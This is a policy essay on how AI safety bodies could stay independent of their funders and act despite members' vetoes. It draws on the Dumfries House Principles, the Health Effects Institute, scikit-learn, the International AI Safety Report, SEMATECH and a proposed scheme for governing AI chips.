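Many of the same companies were involved in a much broader text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which was launched on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September to see whether they could support a common set of principles. The wording then developed through confidential talks, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs. Contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, as well as government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

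News reports disagree about whether the companies signed anything. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) follows the BBC in calling several of them signatories. But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation refers to "participants". George Osborne of OpenAI said the company welcomed the principles, which is a weaker commitment than signing them.

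Most of the ten headings, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", are broad enough for almost anyone to accept, but the details beneath them are more demanding. Faisal reports that a human must make any decision to kill or convict somebody, or to deny them care or freedom. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, says people should also be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security.

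Many of the participants had already made joint promises elsewhere. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all the companies the Ditchley Foundation named except Nvidia. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes layers of internal and external checks. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force and the developers have since agreed on deadlines for it.

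| Subject | Dumfries House Principles | Earlier promise | More demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a dangerous model | "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | Seoul |
| Outside checks | AI should be transparent, and power should not be unaccountable | White House: form a partnership with a third-party evaluator by 31 December 2026 | White House |
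| Life-changing decisions | Humans must decide whether to kill, convict or deny care or freedom | None in either joint text | Dumfries House |
| Work | Create good jobs and protect entry-level roles | None in either joint text | Dumfries House |
| Energy, water and land | Share the costs fairly | Microsoft (2020): remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Microsoft, on carbon |

The new text is weaker than the earlier ones on controlling dangerous models, where the participating developers have most to lose, which is consistent with drift. But it also covers subjects the earlier joint promises left out, and its provision on killing is quite specific. Google ruled out work on weapons in its 2018 AI principles, then removed that pledge in February 2025 and kept a general promise of human oversight. If participants had only written down what the least committed company had already promised,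 the provision on killing would probably have been vaguer. That provision is still narrower than a refusal to work on weapons, because a company could sell a targeting system as long as a person made the final decision.

Specific promises are also easier to check. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company that signed the White House accord to name its outside evaluator, but no similar question would show whether a company had been prudent. LaCasse notes, however, that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, so breaking even a dated promise may have no consequence beyond bad publicity.

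Thesis9 argues that the principles could still be useful because campaigners and regulators can quote them when a company acts differently. A company that welcomed the principles and then removed every route to a human appeal would have to explain why. Stuart Russell, the president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed them but said that companies could not carry on as if they alone decided what happened, according to The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026). MSI Integrity's worry applies here too. If ministers treat the principles as a reason to delay laws, the public could end up with less protection than if nobody had published them.

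The comparison depends on which earlier promises it includes. The Dumfries House text adds something on the environment if it is compared only with Seoul and the White House accord, but it is less exact than Microsoft's own carbon target. The texts also have different purposes. The Ditchley Foundation wanted to set out human values and limits, and said it was not trying to prescribe a system of regulation. A statement of values will usually have fewer dates and duties than an agreement on internal controls, even if its writers were equally ambitious.

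The table also cannot show how the text would have read without the joint process. Anthropic might have written something stricter alone, and Nvidia might have written nothing. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", so some participants wanted different wording, but the talks were confidential and outsiders cannot see what they proposed. Early drafts would be far better evidence of the process's effect than any older promise.

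The Forum's method for rating jailbreaks could provide a clearer test, because anyone will be able to compare the updated version, provision by provision, with the one now open for comment. A weaker final version would not by itself prove that a member had objected, because outside experts can also ask for changes. The Forum could remove most of the doubt about who asked for them by publishing the comments it receives, including those from its own members.

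## Keeping funders away from the choice of research

The companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum also fill its board. Some older bodies take money from interested parties but don't let them choose projects or approve findings. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. About half of its core funding has come from companies whose vehicles cause some of that pollution, and about half from the agency that regulates them.

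### How the Health Effects Institute divides control

In 1977, US law began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's research. Greenbaum (2022), then the Institute's president, describes the result in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Both sides had a reason to pay for better research. The companies had to do health research anyway and gained little from studies that the agency dismissed, while the agency needed evidence that could withstand the companies' objections.

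The Health Effects Institute's annual report for 2025 lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. If they split the industry half of the core budget equally, each would supply less than 3% of the total, so no single company could do much damage by leaving, but the EPA could.

The head of the EPA and the industry sponsors must both approve the members of the Institute's board. None may be a current employee of a sponsor, according to *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (Greenbaum, 2012). Each side can therefore veto a candidate but not the studies that board members later approve. This probably favours uncontroversial candidates, but it also means that a sponsor must object before it knows the research results.

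The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee writes calls for proposals, runs the competitions and oversees the studies. The HigherGov database of US government awards describes the process under the Institute's latest EPA grant: outside experts evaluate the applications, the committee chooses among the applications, and the board checks the whole process before approving the money. The Institute expects to issue one call a year and fund four to eight studies from each.

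The Review Committee, whose members had no part in the study, examines the finished work. At least two biostatisticians take part in every review, and the Institute's contracts let it demand the underlying data. The committee then writes a commentary, which the Institute publishes with the results. Separate reviewers make sense because a committee that picked a study may want to believe it picked well.

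Sponsors keep some influence because the Institute consults them on priorities for its five-year research plan. The latest EPA grant also supports only one theme of the plan, environment and health, so the agency has restricted its money to a programme, though not to a particular project. If the EPA and the vehicle makers both disliked a question, it might never get into the plan, and no rule about selecting proposals would correct that.

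There is decent evidence that the design works. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that officials from the EPA and industry considered the Institute's work credible and objective. But funders that cannot choose the studies will end up paying for some they don't need. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and the auditors suggested more dialogue to produce more projects that both sides considered relevant.

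Results that hurt a sponsor are better evidence of independence than officials' opinions. In 2022, the Institute published a study of 68.5 million older Americans that found a higher risk of death even where fine-particle pollution was below the legal limit, according to RNRF, a conservation nonprofit. The EPA was reviewing that limit at the time, and a tighter one could have raised costs for the vehicle makers that helped fund the research.

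### The Six Cities reanalysis

In its best-known work, the Institute checked other people's research. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study of 552,138 adults, using American Cancer Society data, found that mortality was 17% higher in the cities with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these two studies to set new limits on fine particles.

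Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted other analysts to see the original data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters from an industry-backed group who wore white lab coats and carried signs demanding that Harvard release the data. In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the Institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later asked the Institute to include the Society's study too.

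Both sides funded the Institute, but that alone might not have persuaded them to accept the result. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) explains how the Institute chose the people who would do the work. The board first appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It ruled out anyone who had worked on the original studies but didn't automatically exclude people with public opinions on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had already published doubts about the evidence. Industry could have dismissed a panel without sceptics more easily.

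Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the reanalysis. The panel judged them on their experience with the relevant statistics and with reanalysing other people's data, their independence, and their ability to work with the original researchers and finish on time. It then checked the best applicants for three kinds of conflict: research meant to advance a position on the particle limits, close ties to Harvard or the original researchers, and authorship of any part of the EPA's review of the evidence. The winners were Canadian scientists led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

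A written agreement settled the dispute over confidentiality. Krewski's team got full access to the records but had to keep them in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterwards. The Institute would publish all the methods and results. The original researchers could explain their data and comment on the findings, but they had no part in the new analysis. The team presented its plan for public comment before carrying it out, which made it harder for either side to complain later that it had picked its tests to get a particular answer.

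Krewski's team first repeated the original calculations. It got 28% instead of 26% for the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% for the Cancer Society study. An audit of the records found a few errors, but none materially changed the results.

The team then tried other ways of analysing the data. Adding information on exercise, lung function and marital status made little difference. But the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team adjusted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link also weakened substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution during the study, though it remained statistically significant. The Institute's reviewers added that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution causes deaths.

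The reanalysis supported the original findings but did not settle every scientific question. It used the same people and mostly the same records, and it could not rule out a cause of death that nobody had measured. Some critics remained unpersuaded, including an epidemiologist with a long career at the University of California, Los Angeles, who argued in 2018 that the Cancer Society study contained serious errors and that fine particles do not cause premature deaths.

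According to Harvard Magazine (2018), other critics called the Six Cities study "secret science". The reanalysis could not fully answer that charge, because the records stayed closed to everyone outside the project. Anyone who distrusted Harvard now had a second team's confirmation of the result, which is valuable if that team is independent, but still could not see the data.

The whole process took more than three years. Eleven months passed between Harvard's request and the signing of the agreement on access.

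### Sponsors who may advise but not overrule

Companies can also sit on a committee that plans the work without having the power to overrule the people who do it. This is how scikit-learn, a free software library for machine learning, operates. Its maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, work for universities, companies and the French public research institute Inria. *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development* (Osborne, 2024) is a study of the project based on 25 interviews with maintainers and funders.

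Since 2018, companies have been able to join a consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year. Members have included Microsoft, Nvidia, the insurer AXA and Chanel. Each level brings a different degree of involvement in the committees. The Technical Committee draws up the plan for the software, but it may not override a decision that the maintainers have reached by rough consensus or, if they vote, by a two-thirds majority.

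The maintainers have used this independence. They refused one sponsor's request for documentation changes that they considered free advertising, and a separate dispute ended a company's membership. They also resisted pressure from the French government, which had announced a €32 million grant in 2021, more than 20 times what Inria had put in since 2010. Officials wanted the project to expand into deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, and become a French alternative to American software. The maintainers said the project should stick to its speciality, and the officials gave way.

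Having several sources of income probably made it easier for the project to refuse. The government's money had still not arrived 17 months after the announcement, and the project carried on without it. Another government condition was harder to escape. The government wanted free data science tools that would not compete with French companies, but a free tool competes with almost anything a company sells for the same purpose.

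The two-thirds rule protects the maintainers only while at least two-thirds of them agree. If nine vote, six can settle a question, but a five-to-four split lets the committee step in. A sponsor could therefore gain influence by employing four of the nine, which would be enough to deny the others a two-thirds majority. Nvidia already pays for one full-time maintainer, who is helping the software run on Nvidia's chips. The maintainers welcomed this work, and Osborne reports no attempt to use such jobs to win votes. Even so, the software improves faster in the areas that someone will fund.

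### Governments that advise but do not approve

The *International AI Safety Report* applies a similar rule to governments. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared summary of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel. Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first report.

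Under those rules, when panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat (the staff who run the project) try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government can record its objection this way, but it cannot delete a sentence, whereas governments can do so when they approve the climate panel's summaries.

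Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took much the same approach in the second edition. Reviewers included the panel, campaign groups and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". The panel had nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. China, India and every member of NAAIMES except the United States took part.

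The United States supported the first edition. Bengio said that it commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the text or were just withdrawing from international agreements in general. If the report had required consensus, their refusal could have stopped publication or forced cuts. It was published anyway, but with less political weight in the country where most leading developers are based.

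The other governments gave the report only limited backing. They nominated advisers, but the text does not necessarily represent their views and makes no policy recommendations. These limits make it easier for rival governments to take part, but also to ignore the findings.

The design depends heavily on the chair. Bengio could pick writers who share his blind spots, and the panel could do little except object in a footnote. The second edition dropped subjects covered in the first, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation and wanted to complement a UN panel. Their explanation is reasonable, but the change shows that an agenda can shrink even when no government has a veto.

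The secretariat is another weak point. The UK government (2025) says Britain agreed to provide it until the participating countries found it a long-term international home. For the 2026 edition, nine of its staff came from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio also works. If Britain lost interest, the writers would still have full control of the report but might not have the staff to produce it.

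| | Health Effects Institute | scikit-learn | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where interested parties have a say | Board appointments and the five-year plan | Committees that advise on plans | Nominated advisers and comments on drafts |
| Who makes the final choice | The board, after a scientific committee selects studies | The maintainers, if enough of them agree | The chair, with the writers |
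| Where the design is weakest | One agency supplies about half the core money | Sponsors can employ maintainers | One chair and one main host |

### The working parts and how they fail

Multi-year pooled money lets a body start a study that a funder may later dislike, but it doesn't protect the body when the funding comes up for renewal. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists the same amount for the following five years. The second grant ended in March 2025. The next one began five months later and was worth only $15 million over five years.

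A cut like this also upsets the balance between funders. If the vehicle makers match the EPA's money dollar for dollar, a $10 million cut by the agency costs the Institute $20 million. If they keep paying $25 million, the Institute loses only $10 million, but nearly 63% of its core money then comes from industry. A body could reduce the problem by staggering the grants it receives. If it had five equal funders whose five-year commitments ended in different years, only a fifth of the money would be up for renewal at a time.

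Balanced funding is useful when the funders want different answers. A vehicle maker has reason to attack a study that exaggerates the harm from exhaust fumes, and a regulator has reason to attack one that plays it down. An AI safety body funded half by developers and half by their largest investors would lack this check, because both groups have a stake in the developers' success. The AI Safety Fund's mix of companies and charities is more promising.

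Fixed selection criteria stop a funder from inventing a reason to reject an awkward proposal after reading it. They offer little protection if the funders write them, or if they include a word like "relevant" that can justify any decision. Strict rules on conflicts of interest can exclude too many good people. Greenbaum warned Congress in 2012 against putting the choice of scientists in a "strait jacket".

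This could easily happen in AI, where many experts have worked for a developer or taken its money. Suppose 60 people are qualified to test a model, 40 of them have ties to at least one developer, and 10 have ties to the company that made the model. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer leaves 20 people. Excluding only those with ties to that company leaves 50, but some of them may have ties to a competitor that would benefit from a bad result. A body could let such people take part if it published their ties and put critics from more than one side on the panel, much as the Institute did for the reanalysis.

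The Institute publishes both negative and positive results, and its researchers are also free to publish in journals. A right to publish without approval doesn't protect a study if a sponsor can delay something the study needs. The right is also a problem in AI because some findings could help an attacker, but a sponsor that may withhold anything "dangerous" has a veto again. It would be safer for people not appointed by any sponsor to decide what to withhold, with a time limit, and for the body to announce that it had withheld a result even if it couldn't give details.

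An outside reviewer can catch errors and spin, as long as it can see the data and still exists when the results arrive. A founding agreement could prepare for a closure like Meridian's at the AI Safety Fund by naming a successor, or by letting a board that the funders don't control choose one.

### What frontier AI companies would have to accept

The biggest difference between air pollution and AI is access to what is being studied. Scientists can measure a city's air without a car company's permission. In the Six Cities dispute, the researchers who held the records were under attack and wanted somebody credible to check their work. AI developers control access to their own models and could lose customers over a bad finding.

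Companies that can refuse access study by study can distort results without editing the report. Suppose five models break a safety rule in 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 28% of test runs, an average of 12%. If the developers of the two worst models decline to take part, the average falls to 4%, even though every published number is correct.

Companies would therefore have to promise access when they join, before they know which studies the body will choose. The promise should last as long as their funding commitment and cover unreleased models and usage records, neither of which the Alignment Project offers its researchers. The Six Cities agreement is a good starting point for protecting secrets, because it let outsiders work on confidential records in a secure facility and still publish their methods and results. The body should also name any company that breaks its promise.

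A company might instead leave the shared body. The vehicle makers would still have had a legal duty to test their emissions if they had left the Institute. Governments could create a similar duty for AI companies by requiring independent research on the most capable models and accepting the shared body's work as one way to comply. Large customers could also put pressure on developers by refusing to buy from those that withhold access.

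The other half of the money would need to come from funders who lose if the models are unsafe. Governments could provide it, but a government that wants its own companies to win a race may not object to results that make their models look safer than they are. Several governments would be better than one, and insurers or hospitals could also contribute, since they have interests that developers don't share. The board would also have to exclude developers' current employees, which would be a large change from the Frontier Model Forum.

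The work would also have to go much faster, because by the time a study like the Six Cities reanalysis was finished, the model it examined would probably be several generations old. The body could avoid most of the eleven months spent setting up access if companies signed a standing agreement and it kept reviewers ready. The research would still take time, so such a body would be better at answering questions that outlast one model, such as whether a type of safeguard works, than at deciding whether a particular product may go on sale next month.

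The Health Effects Institute takes no policy positions, partly because its board fears that readers would see later findings as a defence of earlier advice. An AI body that copied this rule could report that a model had helped testers plan an attack, but it could not recommend delaying the model's release. The developer would make that decision, unless a government had the power to make it.

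## Ways to act despite a veto

The Health Effects Institute can choose studies without its sponsors because it doesn't need them to do the research. In a company forum or a government network, however, a project may need the models, staff or signature of the member that objects to it. The other members can still outvote that member, win over its allies, go ahead without it, choose a different task or change what happens when talks fail. Most of these methods have worked somewhere, but with drawbacks.

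### Two European directives

In the late 1980s, European governments were negotiating rules on catalytic converters, which remove pollutants from car exhaust. Each government had a veto, and the talks stalled over small cars because a large group of countries was reluctant. The governments agreed on an ambitious policy after the decision rule changed from unanimity to majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also helped, so the new rule may not have been enough on its own.

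A government that expects to lose a vote may settle early for a concession, such as a later deadline. In the European Union, courts can make an outvoted government follow rules it opposed. A voluntary AI body has no such power, so an outvoted company can leave. If the body uses majority voting, it will keep outvoted members only if they would lose more by leaving than by complying.

Members must also agree to give up their vetoes. EU governments still need unanimity to amend their treaties. They may accept majority voting more readily when it covers many subjects at once, because each expects to win some votes and lose others. If an AI body waits to propose majority voting until its members are arguing about a particular test, the company that opposes the test will probably oppose the new voting rule too.

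The Large Combustion Plant Directive, which limits pollution from power stations and similar plants, passed even though any member government could have vetoed it. Britain wanted the least change and at first had allies. The other governments compensated those allies until Britain was alone, and it eventually gave way. Britain could still have legally blocked the directive, so isolation must have worked by making the veto more uncomfortable to use.

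Winning over opponents one at a time can be much cheaper than paying every opponent. Suppose three governments oppose a directive that would cost each of them $7 million. Blocking it does $12 million of reputational damage, split equally among the blockers. If all three block, each loses $4 million, which is less than the cost of accepting. The directive's supporters can win over the first government for just over $3 million. The remaining two would then lose $6 million each by blocking, so the second will accept for just over $1 million. The third would lose the full $12 million by blocking alone, so it accepts without payment. The supporters pay about $4 million in total, compared with about $9 million if they paid all three governments the first one's price.

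The drawback of compensation is that it rewards members for holding out. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, warn that companies might submit weak proposals to a standards body so that others will pay them to withdraw. Payments between competitors could also raise antitrust problems, since consumers are rarely represented in the negotiations. Members can trade favours instead, but a company that gives way can't be sure that the others will return the favour later.

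Isolating a member also fails if that member doesn't mind being alone. The United States declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report* even though every other member of NAAIMES had taken part.

### Letting members opt in

The European Space Agency (ESA) avoids many disputes by letting members opt out of some programmes. Under its 1975 convention, all members fund the mandatory activities, which include space science, roughly in proportion to their national incomes. They can choose whether to join optional programmes, such as those for rockets and Earth observation, and how much to contribute. A government with no interest in rockets can stay out, so it has little reason to stop the others from building them.

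All members must agree on how much money the mandatory part gets over several years, so each still has a veto there. This gives governments a reason to put expensive or contested projects in the optional part.

To attract contributions, ESA promises that each country's companies will receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays. This can make the work more expensive. Suppose three countries pay €50 million, €30 million and €20 million towards a programme. For the same work, companies in the second country charge 20% more than those in the first, and companies in the third charge 50% more. If each country gets its money back in contracts, the €100 million buys only as much work as the first country's companies would have done for about €88 million. But the promise is still worth making if the second and third countries would otherwise have stayed out, because the programme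 would then have had only €50 million.

An AI research fund could let each company opt into the projects it wanted, such as work on jailbreaks or on monitoring AI agents. It could also guarantee each company's partner universities grants worth as much as the company paid. The guarantee might bring in more money, but it could also let a weak proposal from a partner university beat a strong one from elsewhere.

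Opt-in programmes also leave out subjects that no member wants to pay for, even if all of them would benefit. ESA can put such work in its mandatory part. An AI body would likewise need some pooled money to study questions such as whether competition makes developers cut their testing short. Opting in lets the other members go ahead when one won't pay, but they still can't study a model if the member with the only copy refuses to share it.

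### Small clubs

Willing members can also form a separate body without the reluctant ones. Victor's account of the climate talks supports this approach, since it attributes their failures partly to seeking nearly every country's agreement at once. A few members with similar aims can usually agree on more and reach agreement sooner.

The drawback is that they cover fewer companies. In the earlier example of five companies, excluding the least willing company lets the other four adopt a testing standard of 8 instead of just under 4. If the excluded company tests its own models at 3, average strictness rises to 7, but the least-tested models get slightly less testing than under the joint standard. That is an improvement if safety depends on how well companies test on average, but not if a single poorly tested model can do most of the damage.

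The number of members matters less than how much of the activity they control. The 21 countries that called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 did not include the United States or China, where most of the leading models come from. The three companies planning the Standards Authority build many of those models, but competitors and the public may suspect them of writing rules that suit themselves.

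SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in the late 1980s, had the same mix of reach and doubtful legitimacy. Its members had about 80% of US chip-making capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). But joining was expensive for small companies. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of them, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium, and most said their companies were too small to afford it. The ten companies had generally gained little or nothing from its research.

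A club also needs to offer its members something that outsiders don't get, or companies will wait for the results without paying. SEMATECH at first made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with its help. The equipment makers objected because they needed to sell worldwide, and in 1991 SEMATECH settled for letting its members order and receive the machines first. An AI safety club would find this harder, because reserving a good safeguard for its members would leave people who used other companies' models unprotected.

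### SEMATECH's narrower mission

SEMATECH's founders wanted to catch up with Japan, which had overtaken the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985. The Department of Defense agreed to contribute $100 million a year for five years, and the members had to provide at least half of the budget of about $200 million a year. SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, mainly on a factory in Austin, Texas, to demonstrate advanced production methods for all the members to use.

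The members also competed with each other on production methods. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that they were spending far more on their own methods than SEMATECH was and would not commit their best engineers to the joint effort. It was also hard for the factory to imitate mass production, because SEMATECH's charter didn't allow it to make chips for sale.

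An earlier GAO review found that American companies' share of world sales of chip-making equipment had fallen from 69% in 1983 to 61% in 1988. In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH decided to put more money into strengthening those suppliers. It cut back its work on production methods and dropped some areas, including the testing and packaging of finished chips.

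By 1991, SEMATECH had moved far from its original plan, though sources differ on how far. Irwin and Klenow cite figures showing that spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, which was 56% of that year's budget. GAO put all outside research at about 48% that year, while the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 60% was going to equipment programmes.

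GAO attributes the change to the suppliers' decline and doesn't mention any refusal to share. Members did exchange some production information, and often found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Secrecy was therefore only part of the reason for the new mission, but it helps explain why the mission suited the members. They could all use better equipment, and they could help a supplier improve a machine without showing competitors how they ran their factories.

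LSI Logic and Micron Technology left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that the change had taken SEMATECH away from developing better production processes and into giving cash to equipment companies. SEMATECH also had to choose which suppliers to help. Robert Graham, who ran an equipment company without a SEMATECH contract, told the Los Angeles Times that the consortium's staff were acting as "kingmakers" and usually picked the biggest firm. Some of their choices failed. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* reports that SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, but GCA still closed.

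Other results were better. By July 1992 SEMATECH seemed on schedule to show that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment, although Japanese companies still had lower costs. GAO surveyed 26 equipment and materials suppliers, and 23 said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. Craig Barrett of Intel, a member company, said SEMATECH had "started out trying to be all things to all people" and achieved more once it narrowed its work.

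Economists disagree about what the public got for its money. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending by members and other American chip companies, and estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that members were sharing work they would otherwise have duplicated. In their view, this doesn't justify a subsidy, because companies have a private reason to share such work. A subsidy would make more sense if SEMATECH had persuaded members to do extra research that also helped outsiders, but then members' spending should have risen.

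In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of these results and found substantial errors in how the study reported them. The study's sample of 71 companies included only six of the 14 members, and 12 of the companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When Flamm and Wang added more companies and years, they still found signs that members had reduced their research spending, but the estimates were very uncertain.

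They also dispute the reasoning, because sharing can increase research spending. Suppose two companies each need to do $30 million of groundwork before starting a $20 million project that would earn $45 million. Each would lose $5 million alone, so neither begins. If they split the groundwork, each spends $35 million and gains $10 million. Sharing therefore raises their combined spending from nothing to $70 million. Spending can also fall without any loss of knowledge if companies stop repeating each other's experiments. A change in spending therefore doesn't show whether the subsidy was worthwhile.

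The clearest evidence that members found SEMATECH's work useful is that they paid more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had when the government was matching their money. Their payments don't measure how much everyone else gained. SEMATECH also began working with foreign companies in 1995, on a single project on larger silicon wafers, and had become an international consortium by 1999.

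AI developers that won't compare their training methods could copy SEMATECH by paying for better testing software or by helping the outside evaluators they all use. But SEMATECH's new task was important in its own right, because the loss of American suppliers threatened its members. If an AI body improved its testing software instead of deciding when to hold back a dangerous model, the member that had blocked the decision would get what it wanted.

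### Breaking a tie between rival proposals

Members can deadlock even when they all want an agreement. Two companies may both want a common way of testing models, but each may prefer its own. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Each company knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Neither gains anything until one concedes. Both then benefit in proportion to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner gets a larger share.

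In this model, delay leads the companies to adopt the better proposal. A company benefits from the quality of its own proposal only if it holds out and wins, because if it concedes, it will use its rival's. The company with the better proposal is therefore willing to wait longer, and its rival concedes first.

The wait can be very long if winning matters a lot. If a proposal's quality, q, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model implies that a company will concede after this many years:

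t = −(v ÷ r) × ln(1 − q²)

Here r is the rate at which companies discount future gains, and v measures how much more the winner gets than the loser, so v is 1 if the winner gets twice as much. With a discount rate of 10% a year and proposals of quality 0.5 and 0.8, the company with the weaker proposal would hold out for 2.9 years. If the winner got only 10% more than the loser, that company would give up after about three and a half months. Rules that reduce the winner's advantage, such as limits on what it can charge others to use its patents, can therefore shorten the dispute without changing who wins.

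A neutral party can also improve the result, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better. It lets the companies wait for a while and, if neither has conceded, picks one proposal at random. By then both proposals are likely to be fairly good, because a company with a poor one would already have conceded. The table applies the model to the same range of proposals and shows the average quality of the one chosen, reduced to account for the delay.

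| How the dispute ends | Winner gets twice as much as the loser | Winner gets four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One company gives up | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Random choice after the best delay | 0.57, with a choice after 14 months | 0.53, with a choice after 7 months |

Waiting for a concession is slightly better than tossing a coin at once when the winner gets twice as much, but worse when the winner gets four times as much, because the loss from delay then exceeds the gain from a better proposal. A well-timed random choice is better than either.

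In the model, companies with poor proposals have no reason to hold out for the coin toss. In the first case, a company still waiting at 14 months with a proposal of quality one third would expect its rival's proposal to have a quality of two thirds. It would do equally well by winning with its own proposal or losing to one twice as good. A company with a worse proposal would rather lose, so it concedes earlier.

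Real standards bodies are unlikely to settle disputes by coin toss, but they can give neutral members a deciding vote. In AI, a government institute with no product to sell could choose between two companies' testing methods. The International Organization for Standardization instead lets two thirds of participating members approve a draft, provided they have tried to resolve the objections. Some bodies have strong reasons to decide faster. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1991 that it took an average of 87 months to develop a standard.

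Members should agree on this arrangement before they write their proposals, because a company that knows its proposal is strong will prefer a longer wait. The model also assumes that both companies would rather have either proposal than none. A neutral vote won't win over a company that wants no common test. The most patient company also doesn't always have the best proposal. Large companies often need a common standard less than small ones do, so they may be able to wait longer.

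### Expiry dates and fallback rules

If a policy has an expiry date, a member that likes it can't keep it just by blocking a replacement. In the example of the five companies, the company that wants a standard of 3 won't accept 4 or more while the existing standard is 2. If the standard would otherwise lapse to 0, that company will accept anything below 6. If the standard would otherwise rise to 10, all five companies will accept a standard between 8 and 10.

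Members will argue about the fallback because it largely determines what they can agree on later. They may find it easier to settle it years ahead, before they know who will want to block what.

*Part III* of a report for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a detailed scheme for AI chips. Each chip would contain a secure processor that enforces internationally agreed rules, for example on how developers train powerful models. Every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock down.

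With only those rules, any approver could shut down the chips by refusing to sign a new version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer than all of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. With three approvers, any two could keep the chips running under the existing rules, but all three would have to agree to change them. Two approvers could still act together against the third by refusing an extension.

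Letting a single approver grant extensions would remove that threat, but the approver could then sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which version of the rules they are running, although a government might claim to have lost some chips and keep using them in secret.

The chips could also fall back on basic rules instead of locking down. These rules might allow small computing jobs and most everyday uses of AI but not research on the most advanced systems. A failed negotiation would then do less harm, but Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

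Aarne and Petrie's main alternative to giving every approver a veto is k-of-n approval, in which a change needs k votes out of n. If a state can't block a change alone, the others could slow down the type of chip it relies on or press it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie think major states would probably insist on enough votes to block changes, which would bring the veto back. A basic set of rules would make it easier for states to accept being outvoted, but major states would still be unlikely to give up advanced AI research indefinitely.

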